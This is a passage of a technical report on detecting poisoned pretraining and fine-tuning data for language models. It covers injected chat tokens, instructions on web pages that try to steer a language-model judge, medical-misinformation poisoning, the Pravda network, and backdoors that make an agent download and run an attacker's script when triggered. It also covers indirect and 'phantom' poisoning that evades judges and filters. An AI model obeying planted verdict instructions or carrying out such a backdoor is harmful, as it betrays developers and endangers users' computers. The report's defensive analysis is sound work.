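| Feature | Cheap check | Legitimate pages that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | Alternating speaker labels, or strings that a chat format reserves for marking turns | Interviews, plays, customer-support logs, published chatbot conversations, developer documentation |
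| Instructions addressed to an AI | Phrases that address an assistant or a crawler | Articles on such attacks, guides to writing prompts, site owners' notices about AI training |
| Hidden characters | Character codes that have no visible form | Persian and Hindi text, emoji, pages that mix Arabic and English |
| Hidden passages | HTML styles that make text invisible | Menus, collapsed sections, notes for screen readers |

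Chat transcripts deserve scrutiny because a model may learn from them how an assistant should answer. But deleting every dialogue would also remove text that developers want. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained with chat conversations as examples of good writing, so it probably favours pages that resemble them. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately added 28.6 million documents of instructions and answers to the last phase of training, where they made up about 17% of the tokens.

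A narrower fix deals with the reserved strings that represent a chat model's special tokens, which mark, for example, where a user's turn begins. A web page may contain the same characters as ordinary text. If the developer's software converts them into the special tokens, the page can imitate a real conversation exactly. The software can instead split them into ordinary tokens, which removes their special meaning while preserving programming tutorials that print them.

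Instructions to an AI on a web page have little direct effect in pretraining, because the model learns to predict the text and does not carry it out. They are a greater danger to a language-model judge, which may follow the page's instructions instead of its own and, for instance, give the verdict the page asks for. A classifier that only produces a score has no instructions to override, although other kinds of text can mislead it. A developer can reduce the risk by running the phrase check before the judge and having a classifier score the matching pages instead. Text that asks for a particular verdict is also a better reason to investigate a site than most flags, because few honest pages contain it outside a quotation.

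Hidden characters are the easiest of these features to detect, because a program only has to compare each character with a list of codes. Deciding what to do with them is harder, because deleting every invisible character would damage text in several languages. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes one that prevents two letters from joining, which correct Persian spelling requires, and one that joins several emoji into one. It also has a set of invisible characters that mirror the basic Latin alphabet and can spell out whole sentences. These are now used mainly in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, so a developer could delete them everywhere else with little loss. Removing hidden characters is usually better than removing the whole page, provided that the developer records which pages used them to spell out words.

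A page's styling can hide a paragraph from visitors while leaving its words in the HTML, and an extractor that ignores styling may copy them into the corpus. The extracted text doesn't record which paragraphs were hidden, so a judge that reads only plain text cannot determine whether visitors could see a given paragraph. The developer has to look for hidden passages during extraction, while the HTML is still available.

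## False claims in fluent text: medical misinformation and the Pravda sites

A false medical claim in a well-written article stands out only to readers who know the subject, and experts cannot read a whole corpus. Developers can instead have software compare a text's claims with known facts, or judge the text by its source.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

To measure what false claims do to a model, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, altered The Pile, a public corpus that combines web pages with books, code and research papers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write false medical articles averaging 600 tokens, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000. They then trained models from scratch and replaced part of the training text with these articles:

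- Six models with 1.3 billion parameters each trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which the false articles made up 0.5% or 1%. A seventh model trained on clean text.
- Models with 4 billion parameters each trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with poison rates as low as 0.001%.

Reviewers read hundreds of passages generated by the poisoned and clean models and judged whether each was harmful. Each passage continued a short prompt, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks".

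Vaccine misinformation raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8% at a rate of 0.001% of training tokens, the lowest rate at which the team found a significant increase. According to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is one document in 50,000, about 20 times the prevalence of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens (own calculation).

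The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, including two general tests of language and common sense and several sets of medical questions, some from licensing exams. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and probably few of their questions concern the subjects the team had poisoned. A developer who relies on benchmark scores would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

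Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. They told one to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of this significantly reduced the harmful content. But the models had no training in following instructions, so these measures might work better on a finished chatbot.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

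The team also built a check that flags false medical claims in a model's output. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". They used BIOS, a graph compiled automatically from research papers, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

The made-up sentence "Amoxicillin cures influenza" would go through the check as follows:

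1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims and writes each as a triplet, here "amoxicillin / cures / influenza".
2. An embedding model converts each part of the triplet into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that terms with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The program finds the closest entries in the graph. "Amoxicillin" and "influenza" have exact matches, and the closest relationship to "cures" is "may treat".
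4. The program looks up "amoxicillin / may treat / influenza". Amoxicillin is an antibiotic and influenza is a viral disease, so a sound graph has no such triplet, and the program judges the claim false.
5. The program looks for a negation in the original wording. There is none here, so the verdict stands. For "Amoxicillin does not cure influenza", it would reverse the verdict to true.

The last step is necessary because the embedding models tended to match "does not treat" with "may treat".

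The check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3% on whole passages, compared with 81.3% and 79.7% on single triplets. Recall is probably higher for passages because one false triplet is enough to flag a passage. When the team skipped GPT-4 and tested the program on triplets taken from the graph, some of them scrambled to make them false, recall was 98.8% and precision 100%. The look-up therefore works well, and most errors come from turning prose into triplets or from gaps in the graph.

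The precision on passages reaches 80.3% only because most of the test passages were harmful. The reported accuracy (78.1%), recall and precision together imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones (own calculation).

With that false positive rate, the check would be nearly useless on a corpus. Suppose 1% of 260 million documents are about medicine and 2,000 of these are false articles. The check would flag about 1,840 of the false articles along with 1.5 million legitimate pages, so about one flag in 800 would be correct. GPT-4 would also have to read every medical page.

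The check makes more sense for a chatbot's answers, which Alber and colleagues designed it for. Answers are short, users may act on them, and a false alarm leads only to a warning or a second look. But a flag does not show whether the answer came from poisoned text, an honest mistake on some web page, or something the model made up, and it does not lead the developer to a document.

### Where the check goes wrong

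The table shows four more made-up sentences. The hypothetical graph used here lists amoxicillin as a treatment for pneumonia but not influenza, and it predates a new influenza drug.

| Sentence | Triplet looked up | In the graph? | Verdict | Why the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tablet of amoxicillin cures pneumonia. | amoxicillin / may treat / pneumonia | yes | true | One tablet is not enough |
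| Many patients wrongly believe that amoxicillin cures influenza. | amoxicillin / may treat / influenza | no | false | The sentence rejects the claim |
| The new drug treats influenza. | new drug / may treat / influenza | no | false | The drug works |
| The new drug does not treat influenza. | new drug / may treat / influenza | no | true, after reversal | The drug works |

The first error arises because relationships such as "may treat" and "may cause" cannot include a dose, an age or a length of treatment. The last two arise because a fact is missing from the graph, so the check rejects the true statement and accepts its denial. A larger vocabulary does not necessarily help. Alber and colleagues also tested a thesaurus from the US National Institutes of Health that links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. It contained only about 11% of the true relationships because it mostly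 records synonyms.

Disputed science has no clear place in such a graph, because a triplet is either present or absent. When the team had GPT-4 judge triplets directly for comparison, they told it to answer "false" to anything still under research or debate. That caution makes sense for a medical chatbot, but a corpus filter with the same rule would remove much of the scientific literature. In the 1980s, for example, it would have rejected the first papers arguing that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, because doctors then blamed stress and acid.

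A truth check would do even worse on old books. The Pile includes Project Gutenberg, a library of books published before 1919. Alber and colleagues class it as "stable", meaning safe from planted text, because nobody can now alter the books, although some of their medical advice is outdated. A truth check would flag many pages of a Victorian household manual. It would also flag histories of medicine and articles that quote a false claim to correct it. Models need these texts to learn what people once believed and why they stopped.

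Checking whether a claim is true is therefore a poor way to tell whether somebody planted it. Poisoned documents can also consist entirely of true statements, which a truth check would pass. Rewriting pages into cleaner prose does not help much either, since most of the planted claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment survived it.

### The Pravda network in web archives

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It has no connection with the newspaper *Pravda*. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024.

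The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counts 97 sites under 182 domains and subdomains. The sites publish nothing original. They use software to copy and translate articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The often-quoted estimate of 3.6 million articles a year is based on two days' output from ten randomly chosen sites, one of which published more than half of the total. The site aimed at the United States was not in the sample, and it published more in two days than all ten together. The true number is therefore uncertain and probably higher.

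The American Sunlight Project suspects that the network exists to get text into language models, partly because its sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The project also discusses other possible aims, such as saturating the web or making claims seem more credible by repeating them on many sites. Nobody has shown what the operators intend.

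*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly archive, they would make up about 0.002% of its pages (own calculation).

To test whether a model had been trained on archived text, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could run this test only on other material.

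| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | about 40,000 pages by November 2025 | could not be tested |
| One article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | at least 17 copies in 2023 | yes, almost word for word |
| A site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | no |
| Sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network | pages without their articles | no |
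| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | full text | yes, in the reported cases |

Scripts load the Glassbridge articles, so Common Crawl does not save them.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence supports only part of this. The RT article was very probably in Llama's training data, but a model that can reproduce an article from its opening sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks about the subject. The Doppelgänger result shows that archived text does not always leave a detectable trace, but it doesn't prove that Meta filtered out the site, because models memorise only some of what they train on.

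The Pravda network could have more influence where there is little other text on a subject or in a language. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets (2025)* suggests one way this could happen. Some news sites block crawlers and others do not, which may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised sources.

### Chatbot answers and live search

Most of the public concern about the network comes from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network and report that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers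 in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeated each one, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the citation to support the claim.

They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Their own study is small. It ran on a single day and used only English prompts, five of them from NewsGuard.

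The two teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard sees a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots, which some researchers call "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues think "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, are a better explanation. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in answers about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The two explanations are compatible, because a campaign trying to influence chatbots would do well to publish on subjects nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that people can create data voids artificially.

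Neither study measures poisoned pretraining data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and pass the pages they find to the model. When an answer links to a Pravda page, the link came from this search, and NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data". In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier describes a writer who published an invented ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on the page.

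A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a domain, but this does not remove anything the model learned from that domain in pretraining. To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to switch off search and compare models trained with and without the Pravda network's pages. No published study has done this.

### Detecting a campaign by its source

A developer can remove a known campaign's pages without judging their claims, which matters because much of what the Pravda network publishes is ordinary news. Of 100 sampled articles that its American site published on one day in January 2025, 20 were about an aviation accident in Washington, and a truth check would probably find little wrong with many of those.

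The simplest tool is a domain blocklist. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, a report on a multilingual model, describes removing text from domains under EU sanctions and from the Pravda network. It presents this as the first known case of developers doing so. Since a corpus usually stores each document's URL, a developer can apply the latest list to old crawls just before training.

Blocklists become outdated when a campaign adds or changes domains. VIGINUM first listed five Pravda domains. Researchers knew of 59 domains and subdomains by June 2024 and 182 by February 2025. Between those dates, the operators switched from a separate domain for each country to subdomains of a single one, news-pravda.com. A blocklist of full addresses needs a new entry for each subdomain, while one entry for the parent domain covers them all.

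A careless domain list also removes honest text. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associated with the network. He found almost 2 million matches for 2024 but also about 880,000 for 2020, two years before the network began, according to the American Sunlight Project. About two-thirds of the matches he analysed were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia have established newspapers with Pravda in their names, which may account for many of the matches. Brandizzi estimated that only about 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

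Brandizzi's search of Nemotron, a corpus that NVIDIA filtered for quality, has the same problem. The listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He reads this as propaganda getting past the filters, but established newspapers would also score well for quality.

Blocklists do not stop a campaign's claims from spreading to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in notes that users attach to posts on X. A developer who blocked the network would still collect the Wikipedia articles that cite it, and few developers would want to block Wikipedia.

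To find a campaign that isn't yet on any list, a developer can look for signs that many sites have a common operator, such as near-duplicate text. The Pravda sites copy the same articles. Deduplication already finds such copies, but it usually discards the record of where they were. Saving the addresses in each group of copies would let a developer find pairs of sites that share nearly everything they publish. Sharing some text is normal, since newspapers reprint stories from the same news agencies. Translated copies are harder to match because they have few words in common, so a developer would need a model that compares meaning across languages.

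Leaked AI instructions can also link sites. *Propaganda Forensics (2026)* studied a campaign of 84 sites with AI-written articles. A language model searched the articles for leaked instructions, such as a note confirming that a text speaks positively of Putin, and found at least one on 50 of the sites. A single leak casts doubt on everything else a site has published, so the method works even if most articles contain none.

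Publishing speed is another clue. The Pravda site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than one a minute. However, news agencies and online shops also add pages quickly, and a sudden increase in a site's archived pages may only mean that the crawler has started visiting it more often. DFRLab believes this partly explains the rise in archived Pravda pages.

Shared hosting is weaker evidence on its own, because one server may host thousands of unrelated websites. It is more useful when the sites also share page templates or a web analytics account, or were registered around the same time. The extracted text contains none of these details, so a developer has to collect them from the raw archive or registration records.

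Checking whole sites also reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose a corpus draws on 10 million sites, 97 of which belong to one campaign, and a check catches all 97 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would also flag about 10,000 honest sites, so about one flag in 100 would be correct, compared with one in 1,050 in the example of 250 poisoned documents. Spending two minutes on each flagged site would take about 340 hours, and recognising one campaign site would probably lead reviewers to the others.

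These signs would not reveal an attacker who plants comments on unrelated blogs, because the blogs have different owners and publish at their usual pace.

### Projects that announce their poison

Some people openly try to get crawlers to collect bad text. Poison Fountain, whose text Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, started in January 2026 and asks website owners to link to it, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, Futurism reports. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that generates nonsense for crawlers, to make scraping unprofitable and so relieve websites that AI crawlers are overloading. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some artists and authors are angry that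 companies train on their work.

Poisoned pages are easier to detect when the project behind them recruits in public. Developers can block its known addresses, limit their search to pages collected after the launch, and study samples of the text. If the generator is freely available, they can also use it to produce labelled examples for a poison classifier, though users can modify the generator to produce text that the classifier doesn't recognise.

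A blocklist works less well against nonsense that honest websites serve from their own addresses, because blocking such a site would also remove its real pages. Developers can instead load a sample of pages in an ordinary browser and compare them with what their crawler received, since the programs that generate the nonsense are designed to show it only to crawlers. Many of the sites' owners just want to keep AI crawlers away, so a crawler that respects their stated wishes would probably collect less of this text.

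## Backdoors written as ordinary documents

Blocklists and gibberish filters keep most technical web pages, including manuals, forum answers and changelogs. Hu and colleagues hid a backdoor in this kind of text and tested whether it still worked in a finished agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer.

### Two ways to plant the same rule

In one experiment, researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, and made 0.1% of the tokens poison. The poison taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers then post-trained each model on clean data, first on about 150,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on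 200 shell tasks.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The rest stated the rule in prose, as if documenting how some system works.

The team combined each form with two triggers. The first was a string of characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to slip it into something the agent reads. The second was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which appears without the attacker's help when someone at that company uses the agent.

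### Pass@32

The main measure is Pass@32. The model answers each test prompt 32 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the attack counts as successful on that prompt if at least one answer contains the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

Pass@32 can be much higher than the share of single answers that contain the command. If that share is *p* for every prompt, then:

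```
Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)^32

p = 0.1%   →   about 3%
p = 1%     →   about 28%
p = 10%    →   about 97%
```

The table shows the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Form of the poison | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | Rule in prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary string | Imitated conversation | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
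| Rare string | Rule in prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Imitated conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Prose worked far better than imitation, and larger models were more vulnerable. However, the runs varied a lot. Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7B model with the ordinary string and prose.

The rare string worked reliably on only a few prompts. It worked in 1.8% of single answers. If that rate had been the same for every prompt, it would have worked at least once in 32 answers on about 44% of prompts (own calculation), but the measured Pass@32 was 10.5%.

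Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches a habit of replying, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a rule stated in prose teaches something more like a fact, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor in the 4B model with the ordinary string. Pass@32 was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

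Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After post-training, no poisoned model gave the command in response to any of 300 ordinary shell requests. Testing a model before post-training can miss the backdoor even with the right trigger, since Pass@32 at that stage ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% for the 4B models with the ordinary string and prose.

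### What a content filter would see

Hu and colleagues argue that the prose documents are harder to filter, but they did not run a filter on either form. They also added the poison to FineWeb text that had already been filtered, so the poisoned documents never went through a curation pipeline.

The argument is plausible for the imitated conversations because they contain the markup of public chat formats, which a simple check for reserved strings would find. They are therefore easier to filter than the other form, but the attack barely worked with them.

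The prose documents would pass most of the checks described so far, because those checks measure how a text is written or what it is about. A well-written note about server maintenance has normal perplexity, suitable vocabulary and a harmless subject. Fact-checking does not help either, since no reference work records how a particular company's servers are set up. Rewriting might leave the rule in place, as it left most of the claims that Graf and colleagues planted. A language-model judge could have trouble flagging the document, because many honest installation guides also advise readers to download and run a script.

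A filter could still use some features of the poison. The documents average about 200 tokens (own calculation), so rules on length and sentence count would probably remove some of them. They also all lead to the same web address.

Suppose that one clean page in 1,000 tells readers to download and run a script. A corpus of 100 billion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has 100 million documents, so a rule against such commands would flag 100,000 honest pages. The number of poisoned documents then decides how easily a reviewer would notice them (own calculation):

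| Poisoned documents | Share of flagged pages that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 83% |
| 2,500 | 2.4% |
| 250 | 0.25% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, a reviewer would quickly see that most flagged pages point to one site. With 250 poisoned documents, the reviewer would see mainly installation guides. Hu and colleagues used a fixed address, so they do not show that poison could teach a model to write a different malicious command for each situation.

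### Does a filter need near-perfect recall?

A filter that removes 90% of the poison at random has about the same effect as planting a tenth as much, so Hu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test of their claim about recall. They varied the amount of poison in one series, which used the 4B model, prose documents and the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | Recall of an equivalent filter | Pass@32 | Single answers |
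|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | none | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 99.5% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

On these figures, a filter with 90% recall would have made the command about 100 times rarer in single answers. The slight rise at 2,500 documents is probably noise, because it is the difference between 8 and 14 successful prompts out of 1,000.

However, each row comes from a single training run, and the run in the first row was the most successful of three. The least successful reached only 3.8%, so some of the drop in the table is due to chance.

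Another run suggests that 90% recall may not always be enough, since removing 90% of 500,000 poisoned documents leaves 50,000, which can be too many. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a Pass@32 of 20.8%. The same size of model had averaged 4.0% with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. Chance may explain the difference, or the share of poison may matter as well as the count.

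No run with 2,500 poisoned documents or fewer exceeded 1.4%. If a developer takes 2,500 as the largest tolerable number, the recall needed is:

```
500,000 planted:   1 − 2,500 / 500,000  =  99.5%
50,000 planted:    1 − 2,500 / 50,000   =  95%
2,500 planted:     no filtering needed
```

The claim about near-perfect recall is therefore right for very large attacks. But 500,000 documents is 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for a gibberish backdoor, and an attack that large is much easier to notice. It would make up about one document in 200, so someone reading 600 random documents would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. An attacker relying on blog comments would have to post about 12.5 million for 500,000 to reach the corpus, at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured (own calculations).

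There is less evidence about the ordinary string, although it was the stronger trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test it with any number of documents between 2,500 and 500,000, so nobody knows whether a filter with 90% recall would have stopped that attack. They also expect models much larger than 4B to be at least as vulnerable. Even a success rate of 0.07% per answer, about one in 1,400 encounters with the trigger, may be enough for an attacker whose payload takes over a computer.

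### A limit on tests that read one document at a time

Hu and colleagues' documents were hard to recognise, but poison could in principle be so similar to clean text that no test could separate the two. Total variation distance measures how close a given attack comes to this. It compares how often each possible document occurs among clean documents and among poisoned ones:

```
distance = ½ × Σ | share among poisoned − share among clean |

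recall − false positive rate  ≤  distance
```

The sum runs over every possible document. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of text have the same distribution, and 1 if no document could belong to both.

The second line follows from the definition. We can describe a test by the list of documents it flags. For each document on the list, take the difference between its share of poisoned text and its share of clean text. The test's recall minus its false positive rate equals the sum of these differences. This sum is largest when the list contains exactly the documents that are more common in poisoned text, and it then equals the distance. A test that flags some documents at random is an average of such lists, so it cannot do better.

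As an example, suppose that there are only four kinds of document and that a test can see nothing but the kind:

| Kind of document | Among clean text | Among poisoned text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software guide | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Forum answer | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| News story | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Product page | 30% | 10% | −20 points |

The distance is half of 30 + 10 + 20 + 20, or 40 points (0.4). A test that flags guides and forum answers reaches the limit, with 70% recall and a 30% false positive rate. Flagging only guides gives 40% recall and a 10% false positive rate, a difference of 30 points. Flagging everything except product pages gives 90% and 70%, a difference of 20 points.

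The limit matters most for deletion. A filter that catches 90% of this poison must discard at least 50% of the clean text, and one that catches 99% must discard at least 59%. If the distance were 0, a filter that removed 90% of the poison would also remove 90% of the clean text.

An alarm can still work when the distance is small. Suppose one poisoned document in 100 contains a feature that never occurs in clean text, and the rest are indistinguishable from clean text. The distance is then only 0.01, and no test can catch much more than random selection would. But a test for that feature would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 250 poisoned documents and would never raise a false alarm (own calculation), though the developer would have to know what to test for.

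If the distance between the distributions of poisoned and clean documents were 0, an attacker could not expect the attack to work. Adding the poisoned documents would be no different from collecting more clean text, and a model would learn nothing unusual from them.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, every poisoned document contains an address that probably occurs nowhere in clean text. A test for that address would have a recall near 100% and almost no false positives, so the distance between poisoned and clean text is close to 1. A reader who does not know which address to look for would see ordinary prose.

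### Documents that are suspicious only together

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger and payload has to pick a test that works on average over all the choices the attacker might have made. The limit then depends on the distance between clean text and the average of all possible attacks, which can be much smaller than the distance between clean text and any one attack.

In a made-up corpus of a million clean documents, each document links one of 10,000 pairs of terms, such as a machine and the tool that repairs it. Every pair is equally common, so each occurs in about 100 documents. An attacker picks one pair at random and adds 250 documents that link it.

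Someone who knows the pair can flag every document that links its two parts. This test has 100% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate, so the distance is 0.9999. For someone who does not know the pair, a poisoned document is as likely as a clean one to contain any given pair, so the distance is 0 and no test of single documents can beat guessing.

Counting pairs across documents easily reveals the poison. By chance, a pair would occur about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10, but the attacker's pair occurs about 350 times, about 25 standard deviations above the average. The limit applies only to tests that judge each document separately, so it does not rule out detection by comparing documents.

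In real text, some pairs of terms occur together millions of times and most never do. A million distinct terms form about 500 billion pairs, so many harmless pairs would have counts as high as the attacker's pair. A program that listed every unusually common pair would therefore return mostly harmless ones, the same base rate problem that affects counting single strings. A developer who already suspects a term can look it up in a corpus index instead.

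Counting could be more precise if it accounted for which site each document came from. Removing near-duplicates would probably not help, because Hu and colleagues varied the subject and format of their documents and kept only the rule constant.

### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

Searching for a repeated link between trigger and payload works only if both appear in the text. In indirect poisoning, no document contains the complete trigger or the complete payload. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues described an early form of the method in *Radioactive Secrets* and gave a fuller account in *Winter Soldier*.

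One backdoor method is meant to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. A program then computes texts that, when used for training, change a model's parameters in nearly the same way as the secret itself would. A model trained on a dataset containing these texts should learn the secret, even though the secret is not in the data.

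The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 billion tokens for the two smaller sizes and 10 billion for the largest. The computed texts made up 0.003% of the tokens. A token of the response counted as a success if it was among the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. For responses of five tokens, the success rate was 20% in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these rates.

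This is a weaker result than an ordinary backdoor, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still never appear in the model's output. It is enough for the owner, who only wants statistical evidence of training.

With this method, even a developer who learned the trigger could search the whole corpus for it without finding the documents responsible. But single words from the secret sequence may still be present. In the example from the 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier*, the computed text repeats several words from the response, which comes at the end of the secret sequence. Searching for the rarest words in a suspicious response might therefore find poisoned documents.

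The computed texts are also easy to spot because they look like the scrambled fragments that quality classifiers reject. *Winter Soldier* leaves the problem of making them less noticeable to future work.

Deduplication would probably remove some of this poison too. The team computed 64 texts of 256 tokens for each secret and inserted them repeatedly. If the 0.003% covers four secrets, each text appeared between four and five times in the 10 billion tokens. Keeping one copy of each would cut the share to about 0.0007% (own calculation), below the 0.001% at which the team still found the method effective. The lower share may not be reassuring in a larger corpus, since *Winter Soldier* also reports that the number of poisoned texts seems to matter more than their share.

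Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read normally but repeat an address that a search can find, while the texts in *Winter Soldier* contain no complete trigger but read like nonsense.

### Poison that a fully informed judge misses

*Phantom Transfer* tests poisoned fine-tuning data when the defender knows everything about the attack. The poison is meant to give the model a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan.

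The researchers told a teacher model to love the target and had it answer about 52,000 general requests in as few words as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched one of roughly 100 keyword patterns or that a language-model judge rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining answers were mostly short and unremarkable, such as the name of a capital city or a corrected sentence. The researchers fine-tuned other models on this data and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, president, religion or leader.

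Across 32 such models, an average of 51% of the answers named the target, compared with 0.25% for models fine-tuned on clean data. The effect passed between unrelated models. For example, answers written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Earlier work had found that a similar effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families.

The researchers then applied defences to the data before fine-tuning. The "informed" versions used knowledge of the target, and the informed judge also received a description of the method. The figures are averages over four models and four targets.

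| Defence | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| Removing 10% of the examples at random | 55.7% |
| Removing examples with unusually frequent words | 51.6% |
| The same, informed | 52.8% |
| Language-model judge | 53.3% |
| The same, informed | 47.7% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 35.9% |

None of the word-frequency filters or judges flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of them, depending on the target, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Both kinds of defence caught every example of a cruder backdoor that relied on an odd inserted word. In a test where harmless-looking answers carried information hidden in a code, a judge that knew the code found all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones.

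The judges did poorly partly because the researchers had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to delete suspicious answers when they made the poison. It had already removed most of what it could recognise. A stronger or different judge might find more, but the choice of judge would not explain why rewriting every answer also failed.

Four methods that looked for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples did no better. GPT-4.1 mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers after these methods were applied.

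A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have, came closest to the limit on single-document tests. It sorted examples into five classes, clean text and poison for each of four targets, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that the kinds of text differ, but not by much. It recognised the pro-Stalin data best, with an F1 score of 0.60, and filtering with it cut that attack's success rate to 0%. F1 scores for the other three targets were between 0.26 and 0.42, and after filtering the model still named those targets in 34% to 56% of its answers.

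These results are hard to apply to a web corpus because the attack depends on the share of poisoned data. By default, every example in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In a test with smaller sets, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, whereas Souly and colleagues found that simple backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. An attacker who controls 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is far below the 40% in that test. *Phantom Transfer* acknowledges that adding clean data can weaken the attack if the developer has enough trusted data, and most of a pretraining corpus is text that the attacker never touched.

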